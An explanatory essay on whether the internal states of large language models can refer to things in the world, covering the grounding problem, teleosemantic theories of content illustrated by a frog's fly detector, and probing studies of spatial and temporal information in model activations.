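# Can the Internal States of Large Language Models Refer to the World? The Teleosemantic Argument and Its Critics

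## The grounding problem for language models

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Engineers train it on an enormous body of human writing, and it can then answer questions about cities, diseases or elections. Many current models also take in images, but the simplest are trained only on writing. Philosophers disagree about whether anything inside such a program is *about* cities, diseases or elections, in the way that a person's thought of Paris is about Paris.

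One answer comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state represents a thing when it carries information about that thing and some selection process kept the state because it did so. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply these theories to language models and conclude that some of their internal states do refer to the world. They rewrote the paper in 2025 and published it in a journal in February 2026. They present the grounding problem for language models as the latest form of a problem older than the models.

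### How a language model works

The program first splits a text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. It then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a high-dimensional space. This starting vector, the token's embedding, is the same wherever the token occurs. The model passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens in the passage, so the vector for "bank" becomes different after "river" than after "savings". The vectors that arise as the model processes a text are its activations, and "internal state" will mean a vector of this kind.

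The model uses its final vectors to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "The dog barked at the", it might give "postman" a probability of a few percent and "theorem" almost zero. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Training has two phases. In pre-training, the procedure takes a stretch of real text, has the model predict each next token, compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that fix how the layers transform vectors) so that the right token becomes more probable. In symbols, for a text of tokens x₁, …, x_T, pre-training lowers the sum

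−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

Every term in this sum is the probability of one token given other tokens, so objects such as dogs and postmen are not part of the calculation. The result is a space in which tokens from similar contexts have nearby vectors, with "dog" close to "puppy" and far from "theorem". Linguists had proposed decades earlier that one can infer a word's meaning from its contexts, an idea known as the distributional hypothesis.

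The second phase, fine-tuning (many researchers now call it post-training), turns this text predictor into something like an assistant. Engineers train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. They also collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, and adjust the model to make responses like the preferred one more probable. Sometimes they reward it for results that a program can check, such as a correct sum. People can rank responses by whether they are true, a criterion that next-token prediction alone does not use.

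### Dictionaries, octopuses and vectors

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the meaning of an AI system's symbols could belong to the system itself. Typical AI programs at the time manipulated symbols by explicit rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes. A programmer could replace DOG with XQ7 throughout, and the program would run exactly as before. People could interpret the symbol as referring to dogs, but they, not the program, supplied that meaning.

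In the first version of Harnad's illustration, you must learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Looking up unfamiliar characters leads you only to more unfamiliar characters, never to their meanings. This is hard, though perhaps not hopeless, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. In the second version, you must learn Chinese as your *first* language from the same dictionary. Harnad thinks that this is impossible, and that it is closer to the position of a purely symbolic program.

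Harnad proposed solving the problem by tying a basic stock of symbols to sensory representations and letting other symbols inherit the connection. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight could identify a zebra the first time they saw one, using only the description "horse and stripes". Harnad had raised the problem for programs made only of symbols, and he suggested that neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, might help solve it by linking names to sensory patterns.

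Thirty years later, Bender and Koller (2020) applied the worry to networks that learn from text. Their paper, *Climbing towards NLU*, separates form from meaning. Form is anything observable in language, such as marks, bytes or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, a set M of pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use expression e to convey intent i. They argue that because the intents concern something outside language, a system that receives only expressions cannot learn to pair them with intents.

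Bender and Koller illustrate the point with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how one castaway will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in his place. It handles small talk well, but when the other castaway describes how to build a coconut catapult, it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. When she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot give her a useful answer.

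The story contains a prediction about behaviour as well as a claim about meaning, and the prediction has held up poorly. Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got back "You're not going to get away with this!". Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that later models often give plausible advice on such questions, so they retell the story with an octopus that the castaways may never detect. Its messages still seem to mean nothing except to the people who read them. A defender of reference in language models has to answer that intuition with more than evidence of good performance.

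Bender and Koller also limited their claim to models trained only to predict strings. They allowed that a model trained on reading-comprehension data, which specify semantic relations between pieces of text, might learn some aspects of meaning. Today's chatbots have all been fine-tuned, so the octopus thought experiment arguably describes only the first phase of their training.

A language model transforms vectors, which are lists of numbers, through algebra that depends only on the numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term "vector grounding problem" for the question of how these vectors can refer to anything in the world rather than only relate to other vectors. They concede that a vector's position reflects how people use the corresponding word, whereas a symbol's shape is arbitrary. But that position is still relative to other vectors, so the model seems to face the same problem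 as a system that relates symbols only to other symbols.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic meaning

Both problems rest on a contrast that Harnad drew with the example of a book. The symbols on its pages have meaning, but only because readers bring it to them. Meaning of that sort is extrinsic. It depends on an outside interpreter, and without the interpreter there are only shapes. A state has intrinsic meaning when what it means does not wait on anyone's interpretation. Coelho Mollo and Millière count as extrinsic any words that ants happen to trace in sand. They count as intrinsic the activity of the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, since those cells represented edges long before any scientist described them. (They also put ordinary human speech on the intrinsic side, because it gets its meaning from the speaker's own mental states. On this point they differ from a reader who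 would file all written marks with Harnad's book.)

A system's internal states have intrinsic meaning if they mean something without a human assigning them a meaning. What they mean may still depend on things outside the system, and the system may have acquired that meaning with help. A person who has only read about enriched uranium, for example, can still think about it. The fact that language models get everything they have from human writers therefore does not by itself show that their states lack intrinsic meaning. An objection would have to claim that those states mean nothing until a human assigns them a meaning.

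Appealing to the people who wrote the training text does not settle the question either. A photocopy of a letter means what the letter's writer meant, but a language model mostly produces sentences that nobody has written before, so there is usually no particular writer whose meaning the sentence could carry over.

### Five things called grounding

Researchers use "grounding" for several different relations, and some quarrels about whether models are "grounded" come from that alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. Applied to a system's representation of the word "dog", they are:

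- Referential grounding connects the representation to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as a stored image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it to the representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the work that two speakers do, by asking and correcting, to make sure that they have the same thing in mind when they say "dog".
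- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of information, for instance a database of facts about dogs.

They argue by elimination that only the first can solve the problem. A stored image of a dog is itself a representation, so linking the word to it doesn't explain what makes the image an image of dogs. If resemblance to dogs explains this, then the resemblance makes the connection to the world, and the link between word and image only passes it on. Relational grounding links words only to other words, as a dictionary does. Communicative grounding assumes that each speaker already has meaningful representations to bring into line with the other's. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, matched patients' symptoms against a database of rules about blood infections, but those rules were symbols that needed a meaning as much as the doctor's typed query did.

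Logical words such as "and" are the one exception. The inferences that "and" licenses plausibly make up its whole meaning: from "A and B" one may infer A, and from A together with B one may infer "A and B". If so, a model that learned these inferences from text would have learned all of the word's meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, but they treat logical words as a small and special class because such words are not supposed to stand for things in the world.

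Referential grounding is defined as whatever makes a representation "hook onto" the world, so the elimination was almost bound to favor it. The useful result is that a link between two representations does not by itself explain how either one refers to an object. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind but still considers the problem unsolved.

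The step about the senses is the weakest. Harnad holds that sensory representations are causally connected to their objects and so do lead out of the circle. According to the summary in Rhee (2026), *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the published version of the paper recognises two kinds of sensorimotor grounding: a link to sensory representations, and direct contact between sense organs (or sensors) and the world. The argument by elimination rules out only the first. Direct contact does reach the world, so setting it aside requires the further claim that reference is possible without it.

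Rhee, a physicist, objects instead to the metaphor of the hook. He thinks it suggests a line from one isolated word to one isolated thing, when people judge what a speaker refers to from a whole pattern of use, distinction and correction. On his view, a model could refer to things only through the relations among words. He agrees that these relations are no substitute for a connection to the world, so relational grounding is still ruled out as a rival, but ruling it out should not suggest that the relations contribute nothing to reference.

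### States, words and understanding

Suppose a model answers a question about France with the word "Paris". One can ask whether some activation inside the model refers to Paris, whether the printed word does, and whether the model understands what it has printed. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

Rhee reports a line of argument from Mandelkern and Linzen, and from Koch, that a model's words can inherit reference through the historical chain of human use from which the training text comes. If that is right, "Paris" in a model's output may refer to Paris regardless of what happens in the model's activations. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue, by contrast, that a model's sentences have no meaning because the model lacks the necessary intentions. "A bat is stuck in the window" can concern an animal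 or a piece of sports equipment, and they argue that the speaker's intention settles which. They extend this to all expressions, since any string of sounds or marks admits countless interpretations.

Neither argument is about internal states, though the second depends on a claim about them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have the relevant intentions partly because, they argue, training on text gives a model no information about the things words refer to. If some activations do carry such information, the two philosophers lose that reason and would have to rely more on their other one, which concerns how models are trained and how they process information. Coelho Mollo and Millière start instead with internal states. On their account, if an internal state refers and helps to cause the output, the output gets its meaning from that state.

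Representing something is different from understanding it. A cell in the visual cortex can represent an edge, but nobody supposes that the cell understands edges. John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules, was an argument about understanding, and Harnad used it to introduce his own problem. In their 2023 text, Coelho Mollo and Millière separate Harnad's problem from Searle's, arguing that Harnad asks how symbols inside a system can be meaningful whether or not the system understands anything. They keep this distinction in a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, where they deny that having states with content entails having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

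### The argument in premises

The teleosemantic argument is directly about internal states. The final abstract of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding: a state must stand in the right causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. For a state to refer to dogs, for example, training must have kept it because it carries information about dogs. It is not enough that training happened to produce a state that correlates with dogs. The conclusion is modest, since one state in one model that meets both conditions would make it true.

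1. Some internal states of language models carry information about things in the world outside language.
2. Training selects some of these states for carrying that information.
3. A state that carries information about a thing, and that a process of selection kept for carrying it, refers to that thing.
4. So some internal states of language models refer to things in the world.

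## How teleosemantics explains reference

Premise 3, the step from information and selection to reference, comes from teleosemantics. Philosophers developed the theory for animals long before language models existed. In *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) credits the first full formulation to a 1984 book by Ruth Millikan. The standard example is a frog that catches flies.

Imagine a frog with a detector, a nerve cell that fires whenever something small and dark moves across the frog's view. The firing makes the frog shoot out its tongue at that spot. Over 10,000 moments of the frog's life, something small, dark and moving goes by in 100, and the detector fires only in those. Of the 100 things, 95 are flies and 5 are pellets that an experimenter flicks past. A theory of reference should give the firing's content, meaning what it is about or presents as being the case, and explain when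 the firing is wrong.

### Information

The simplest idea is that the firing represents flies because it goes along with flies. In terms of probability, a state s carries information about a condition F when

P(F | s) ≠ P(F),

that is, when the probability of F given s differs from the probability of F overall. The overall probability of a fly is 95 in 10,000, or 0.0095. Given a firing it is 0.95, so the firing carries information about flies.

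The detector's firing also carries information about many other things. It raises the probability of a pellet from 0.0005 to 0.05, a hundredfold increase, and raises the probability of a fly by the same factor. It also lowers the probability that nothing is passing from 0.99 to zero, which counts as information too. Picking the strongest correlation doesn't single out flies, because a firing makes it certain that "a fly or a pellet" is there and almost certain that a small shadow is crossing the frog's retina. Flies correlate less strongly with the firing than either of these. Moreover, whenever s carries information about F, F carries information about s. The fly therefore carries information about the frog's detector, yet nobody thinks that flies represent frogs' nerve cells. Martínez lists this asymmetry of representation among the constraints on any theory of representation.

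A worse difficulty is that the crude causal theory cannot account for error. If the firing represents whatever causes it, and pellets cause it as well as flies, then its content is "a fly or a pellet", which is true on all 100 occasions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a human example, in which Joan glimpses a small fox and takes it for a cat. On this theory, her belief is about "a cat or a small fox", so it is correct. Whatever causes a would-be mistake becomes part of the content, so no mistake is possible. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Many philosophers think that a state that could never misrepresent anything would not be a representation.

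### Use

Martínez discusses the rings in a tree stump, whose number correlates with the tree's age. A forester can read the age off them, but nothing in the tree uses the count. Severe drought or fire can leave a tree with fewer rings than years, and it would be odd to call the stump mistaken. If a forester says that rings stand for years in a normal climate and that this stump is an exception, the forester has decided what counts as normal. Martínez objects that theories of this sort explain what a state represents *for the scientists* who study it, when the aim was to explain what it represents for the system it belongs to. In Harnad's terms, the rings would have extrinsic meaning, like the words in a book.

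Most teleosemantic theories therefore require that the system itself use the state. They describe a producer, which makes the state, and a consumer, which responds to it. In the frog, the visual system produces the state, and the mechanism that aims and shoots the tongue consumes it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, allows that a consumer "interprets" a state, but only in the sense that it acts in a way that suits some circumstance. If interpreting meant having a further thought, that thought's meaning would need explaining too, and the explanation would never end.

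Use doesn't explain error either. The frog's tongue mechanism responds the same way to flies and pellets, so describing its behaviour gives no reason to call snapping at a pellet a mistake. Calling it a mistake requires a standard of success that doesn't depend on an observer's opinion about what frogs should eat.

### Selected effects

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, since ancestors whose hearts pumped well survived to pass them on. An item's selected-effects function is a past effect that explains why such items still exist. An item can have a function without performing it. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why it counts as damaged.

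The frog's detector has a similar history. Ancestral frogs whose detectors triggered the tongue caught food, which helped them survive and breed, so frogs today inherit the mechanism. Only snaps at nourishing things helped preserve the detector, while other snaps wasted a little effort. This history therefore determines which snaps count as successes or failures without an observer having to judge them, and it makes a snap at a pellet today a failure.

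Papineau states this as a general schema. A producer makes a state R, and a consumer responds to R with behaviour B, whose biological purpose is to achieve some end E. R then represents C, the condition that ensures B achieves E. For the frog, R is the firing, B is the movement of the tongue, E is getting fed, and C is the presence of food where the tongue lands.

What a state usually responds to does not determine its function. If the numbers were reversed, so that 95 of the 100 things were pellets and 5 were flies, the detector would fire mostly at pellets. But if a wasted snap did little harm and a meal brought a large benefit, the meals would still explain why the detector exists. Papineau imagines vervet monkeys whose "eagle" call is nearly always a response to a cloud or an aeroplane. Those calls are still false alarms, because only the real eagles explain why the call survived. Better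 statistics about when a state occurs could never establish its function, because the function depends on the consequences of past occurrences.

The functions also have to come from a process that does not depend on anybody's thoughts. If the detector had its function because a designer intended it to find flies, the theory would explain the content of the firing by the content of the intention. Natural selection avoids this because it involves no intentions. The drawback is that content then depends on history, so Swampman, who forms by chance as an exact duplicate of a person, would represent nothing.

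### Four accounts of one frog

Teleosemanticists agree that functions help to fix content but disagree about which functions do so and how. The theories of Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea lead to different conclusions about the same 100 snaps.

| Theory | What fixes the content | Content of the firing | Snaps in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | What the state has the function of indicating | Something small, dark and moving; or a fly, if pellets fall outside normal conditions | 0, or 5 |
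| Millikan | What the consumer needs in order to succeed | Frog food | 5 |
| Neander | What the producer has the function of responding to | Something small, dark and moving | 0 |
| Shea | The correlation that most directly explains success | A fly, or flying food | 5 |

Dretske's starting point is indication. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his definition, a state indicates a condition only if the condition obtains and its probability given the state is 1, so long as certain background conditions hold. Nothing can indicate falsely. But a state can have the *function* of indicating something and fail to do so, which leaves room for error. In the frog's case the probability of a fly is 0.95, so the firing does not indicate flies. It would do so only if the experimenter's pellets counted as a disturbance of the background conditions, as they might in a pond where every small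 dark moving thing is a fly. (Martínez describes Dretske's notion more loosely, as one thing raising the probability of another. On that reading the firing indicates flies without any such adjustment.)

Dretske found a difficulty in certain ocean bacteria that are killed by oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them along the magnetic field, down into oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. The magnets have then misrepresented where the mud is if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske at first answered that a creature can have definite content about something only if it can learn new ways of detecting it, because no fixed list of nearby signs could then be the content instead. That would rule out definite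 content in the frog's inborn detector and in much of human perception, and he later seems to have given it up as a general requirement.

Millikan bases a state's content on what its consumer needed on the past occasions that explain why the consumer exists. The frog's tongue mechanism has the function of feeding the frog, and it did so when there was food in front of the frog. So the firing means that there is frog food here now, which is true if the frog is facing an edible beetle and false if it is facing a pellet. One worry is that an infected fly would not have helped an ancestral frog either, so the content might have to be "uninfected food". Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of matching its states to something that specific only if its input carried information about infection, which it doesn't. This reply is reasonable, but it makes her theory depend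 on what the producer can detect as well as on what the consumer needs.

Neander argues that what a representation refers to depends on the function of the system that produces it. A sensory system has the function of responding to certain causes, and the state it produces represents those causes. A frog's eye and brain respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. So a frog that snaps at a pellet is unlucky, but its neural firing is correct. Misrepresentation is still possible. For example, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

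Her theory has to explain why the firing represents the thing in the air and not the light reflected from it, since the frog responds to both. She answers that selection favoured responding to the light *because* this was a means of responding to the thing, not the other way round. Some critics doubt that this answer fits with the rest of her theory.

Paul Pietroski invented a story about which the two approaches disagree more sharply. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy it, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the rising sun. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents a place free of snorf, even if no living kimu has ever met a snorf or could recognise one. Pietroski finds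 this absurd and points out that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would walk straight to it. On Neander's theory, the state represents red, as Pietroski thinks it should. Millikan accepts the strange consequence of her own theory. She thinks that what a state represents can differ from what causes it, and asks how else a tortoise could represent something as food, since being nutritious is not a visible property.

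Shea's theory differs from the others in three respects. It doesn't require a separate consumer, which makes it easier to apply to brains, where most parts both send and receive signals. It also accepts more sources of function, since a behaviour can persist because of evolution, learning from feedback, or having kept the individual organism alive. If an animal learns to reach to the right when a light comes on because there is then a peanut on the right, the peanuts explain why the habit stuck, regardless of the animal's evolutionary history. Finally, the theory allows internal states to be useful to a system in ways other than by correlating with something. Relations among the states may mirror relations in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.

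According to Egan's summary, Shea requires that an internal state, besides having a function, bear a usable relation (a correlation or a correspondence in structure) to features that matter for the task. The system must also process the state by an algorithm that is crucial to performing the task. The correlation between the frog's internal state and flies directly explains how the frog catches them. The state's correlation with shadows on the retina explains this only because the shadows correlate with flies. Shea therefore concludes that the content concerns the fly, but he does not think there is any further fact about whether it is "a fly" or "flying food".

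### Fly, food or speck

These philosophers can agree on every fact about how frogs eat. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) describes a catch in eight steps. A speck crosses the frog's view and casts an image on the retina. A state arises in the nervous system, the tongue shoots out and meets the speck, and the frog swallows it. The speck is an insect, and digesting it helps the frog to live and breed. All eight steps help explain why frogs have this mechanism. If the state represents whatever was present on past occasions when things went well, then the speck, the insect and the retinal image all qualify. Such a theory leaves content indeterminate, meaning that one state meets its conditions for having two or more different contents.

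The problem arises even if all flies are small dark moving things and all small dark moving things are flies. Fodor argued that frogs that caught one would then also have caught the other, so selection cannot distinguish between them. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that frogs were nourished by the flies' being food, not by their being small and dark. This does show which property explains why snapping at flies benefited frogs. But the flies' darkness and movement were also causes, because they triggered the frogs' detectors. Both sets of properties contributed to selection, and the appeal to causes does not establish which part of the causal chain determines the content.

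Papineau uses Neander's idea that a component's specific function is the most immediate effect it is there to produce. The heart's specific function is pumping, not getting oxygen round the body, because oxygen delivery can fail when the heart is sound but the lungs are at fault. This excludes survival and good health from what the frog represents, because a frog that swallows an infected fly has still got its food. It is less clear that this settles whether the frog represents food or specks, because one can describe the mechanism's immediate job as getting either of them into the mouth. Others combine the candidates. Nicholas Agar takes the content to be "small, dark, moving frog food". Marc Artiga favours the natural kind that explains why those properties occur together, so the frog represents a fly.

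Bergman proposes accepting the indeterminacy. He treats each candidate content as one respect in which the present can match past successes, so correctness becomes a matter of degree. A snap at a fly is correct about both the speck and the insect, a snap at a pellet is correct only about the speck, and a brain-damaged frog that snaps at a hand is wrong about both. This account still allows for error and still links content to behaviour, because the candidate contents are compatible with one another. They would not be compatible if the firing meant both "an insect" and "no insect". However, philosophers usually think of truth as all or nothing. Bergman suggests that a representation's correctness need not be the same as its truth, and he admits that anyone who says this has to explain how people manage to call sentences true.

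For a frog this seems acceptable, me­rely because so little depends on the choice.

Another reply is that explanatory practice settles content as far as anyone needs. People attribute content to states to explain what animals do, so the right content is the one that explains their behavior, and where two candidates explain it equally well there is nothing left to decide. Shea treats "fly" and "flying food" this way. But different researchers want to explain different things. Neander drew on neuroscientists who study how a toad's visual system picks out its prey, and they describe what it detects by size, shape and movement. Explaining why a toad does badly in a place full of small, dark, inedible things requires saying that it took them for food. Explanatory practice can therefore assign different contents to the same state, depending on the question.

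It also risks bringing back the outside interpreter. Shea reports Egan's charge that his theory contains an unrecognised pragmatic element, which would make content depend partly on the purposes of whoever is explaining. Content would then be partly extrinsic, and a language model's states would have it only in the way that tree rings do. Shea's best defence is that he starts from causal facts, such as whether a correlation helped to keep a behaviour going, and these do not depend on who is asking. They rule out many candidate contents, and the explainer's purposes could affect only the choice among those that remain.

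### The choices that matter for language models

Writers make mistakes and invent things, so a state that a model acquires from their text will rarely guarantee anything about the world. Premise 1 therefore fails if information requires a probability of 1, but it may be true if information requires only a change in probability.

Premise 2 needs functions that do not come from biological evolution. Neander's definition of a physiological function mentions genotypes and natural selection, so as it stands it cannot apply to a computer program. Dretske, Millikan, Papineau and Shea all allow functions to come from learning, but Shea warns that some kinds of learning produce only vague ones. For example, an animal whose brain merely picks up patterns in sound may learn the song of a loon, a water bird. It remains open whether the learned pattern is about loons, one particular loon or just the sound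 until the animal acts on it and feedback favours the result. The same question arises for a model trained on patterns in text, since what it learns could be about the words or about the things they stand for.

The choice between producer and consumer matters because a text-only model receives only text. If a theory like Neander's can be extended beyond the senses, it implies that the model's states represent words, unless training favoured responding to words *as a means* of responding to things. On a theory like Millikan's, a state could represent something the model never detects, as the kimu's state does. But what the consumer needs depends on what counts as success, which might be a correct next token or an answer that people like. It is also hard to say which part of a network is the consumer when each layer passes its results to the next. Shea's theory avoids that difficulty, and because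 it allows for structural correspondence, it may give models another way to refer.

The frog's signal also differs from a name. Its firing represents a whole situation, the presence of food here and now, and is true or false by itself. A state that refers to Paris would be more like part of a thought, and Paris is usually far from the computer. Teleosemanticists have had more success explaining signals than concepts, so a defender of premise 3 has to assume that the theory works for concepts too.

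Whether indeterminacy undermines the argument depends on what the candidate referents are. A frog's internal state that is indeterminate between flies and flying food still refers to something in the frog's environment. But if a model's state is indeterminate between the city of Paris and how people use the word "Paris", the theory has not shown that the state refers to anything outside language.

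## Whether training on text gives a model information about the world

According to premise 1, some internal states of language models carry information about things outside language. To carry information about a condition in this weak sense, a state only has to change the probability of that condition. Any information that a text-only model's states carry about Lisbon, for example, must have come through what people wrote.

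### The imprint of the world

People who write about Lisbon mention the Tagus, the trams and the Portuguese language because they find them there. If the city stood on a Norwegian fjord, they would have written different things, and training on their writing would have produced different parameters and a different activation at the word "Lisbon". The city therefore causally affects the model's activations through what people write about it, which is why Coelho Mollo and Millière describe text as bearing the "imprint" of the world.

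They add that word order often follows the order of things. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events as they happened, and "here and there" puts the nearer place first. But such general patterns would give a model very little information about any particular city, so most of what it learns about a city has to come from which words appear together.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation of how training on text gives a model information about places and dates. How often the words for two places occur together depends mostly on how far apart the places are, and the same is true of words for times. The paper proves that in simple word-embedding models this pattern is enough to arrange place words on a curved sheet, like a map, and historical dates along a curve. Its predictions also hold for a range of larger models. A model's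 vectors can therefore contain a rough map even if the training text contains no coordinates.

### Learning from other people's words

Many human thoughts are connected to their objects indirectly, as most people's thoughts about enriched uranium are, which weakens the objection that a language model's connection to the world through text is too indirect to count. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives the example of Aristotle, to whom he is linked only by historical texts and testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also learn from one another what a democracy or a university is, and regard a language model as one more link in such chains of learning.

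Both sides accept that a person learning from testimony differs from a text-only model. A person's links to Aristotle are indirect, but the same person has met other men, sat in classrooms and held books. Someone reading about uranium has lifted heavy things and seen metal. Each new piece of testimony joins a stock of representations that the person got by perceiving and acting. A text-only model has no such stock, because all its links to the world are indirect. The reader resembles Harnad's student of Chinese as a second language, and the model resembles his student of Chinese as a first language.

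This difference doesn't affect premise 1. If a friend calls to say it is raining in Lisbon, the call raises the probability of rain there, even if the friend heard it from someone else. Information can weaken with each step, and it disappears if the people in between say the same thing whatever the weather, but there is no fixed limit on the number of steps.

The disanalogy limits what the uranium example can prove. The example shows that someone can think about a thing without direct contact with it, but not that a system with no direct contact with anything could think about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model's states about uranium refer to uranium, but that conclusion also depends on their other premises. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, treats grounding as a matter of degree. He says that large bodies of text "somehow mirror the world" and credits language models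 with only an indirect causal grounding.

### Reading a map off the activations

A model's fluency is poor evidence that training on text has given it information about the world. Grindrod imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model would plausibly predict the next token well and write convincing new passages, though there would be no world for its states to carry information about. He uses the case to argue against premise 2, but it is also a reason to examine a model's activations directly.

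Researchers look for information in a language model's activations with a probe, a small statistical model trained to predict some fact from those activations. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) stress in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the probe has no access to the original input. If it predicts the fact well for new cases, it must be getting the information from the activations.

The best-known probes for place and time come from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They took the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, along with four other sets of names, titles and headlines. They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of open models from that year, and saved the activation at the last token of the name. In the smallest Llama-2 model this is a list of 4,096 numbers, a₁ to a₄₀₉₆. A linear probe predicts the latitude of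 the place as a weighted sum of them:

ŷ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆ + b.

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights that make the squared errors small for one set of places, with a penalty on large weights so that the probe doesn't simply memorise the answers. The researchers then test it on places that it has not seen. They score it by

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true latitude and ȳ the average one. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0.

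Suppose a name is drawn at random from the list of places. If the activation for that name makes it more likely that the place is in southern Europe, then the activation carries information about where the place is. The probability concerns the random draw, since the latitude of a particular place, such as Lisbon, is fixed.

For the largest Llama-2 model, the probes scored 0.91 on places around the world and 0.84 on the years historical figures died, but only 0.36 on locations within New York City, many of which are obscure. Probes that could also fit curved relationships did hardly any better.

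### What a high score proves

A probe can be accurate because of what it learned during its own training. Suppose a model's activation for a place contained one number for each country, which was 1 if the place was in that country and 0 otherwise. A probe predicting latitude could give Portugal's number a weight of 39 and Norway's a weight of 62, and it would put every Portuguese town at 39 degrees north. The probe would have learned those latitudes from the researchers' labels, and the model would represent only which country each place was in.

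Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem and tested for it by training the probe with one country left out at a time. They scored each place by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. For the largest model, this share was 7 percent when the place's country was in the probe's training data and 16 percent when it was left out. Random guessing would give 50 percent. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. They considered this weak evidence that the model had learned something like a map, because features for larger regions might produce the same result.

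A newer comparison makes the map look more doubtful. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis on the same places and historical figures, but replaced the model's activations with static word vectors. A static vector is a fixed summary of the words that a given word tends to occur near, and no network processes the name in context. He also tried vectors that belong to whole Wikipedia articles, so that a place has its own vector even if it shares its name with other places. His results for 5,984 places that the probes had not seen were:

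| What the probe received | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of static vectors for the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Static vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Activation of the smallest Llama-2 model | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

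The language model is clearly the most precise, but much of its lead comes from putting places in the right country. Someone who knew only each place's country could score 0.96 on latitude by guessing that country's average. Within a country, where a map should help most, the model's predictions follow the true positions only loosely. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every set of vectors did worse than guessing the average of the missing places. On people's years of death, the Wikipedia vectors did about as well as the language model.

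He also looked at which words might provide the information about longitude. Names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while names of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue". The use of these words correlates with longitude, though none of them states it.

His comparison has limits. The Wikipedia vectors had an advantage because each name was already matched to the place it meant, and they came from the same encyclopedia as the list of places. The largest language model he tested was the smallest Llama-2, so bigger or newer models might do better on the tests it failed. He also claims only that probe scores can't establish that language models have internal models of the world, not that they lack them.

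Barenholtz reproduced the 2023 numbers almost exactly for that model, but the conclusion that Gurnee and Tegmark drew from them is now weaker. They concluded that language models learn representations that reflect the real world rather than superficial statistics, but superficial statistics turn out to reflect much of the real world too. This supports Premise 1, because static word vectors that help to predict where cities are carry information about the world, so a defender of the premise doesn't need to show that the model contains a map.

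### Information that the model uses

Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a probe might recover a fact that plays no part in the model's own processing, either by computing it from other information or by finding a trace that the model doesn't use. A researcher with a probe may therefore be like a forester who tells a tree's age from rings that the tree itself doesn't use.

Premise 1 could be true even if the information never affected the model's output, but Premise 2 could not. Training adjusts a model according to its output, so it cannot have kept a state for carrying information that never affected that output.

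Researchers test whether an activation affects a model's output by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If the number that seems to encode a date affects the model's answers, raising it should make the model give a later date.

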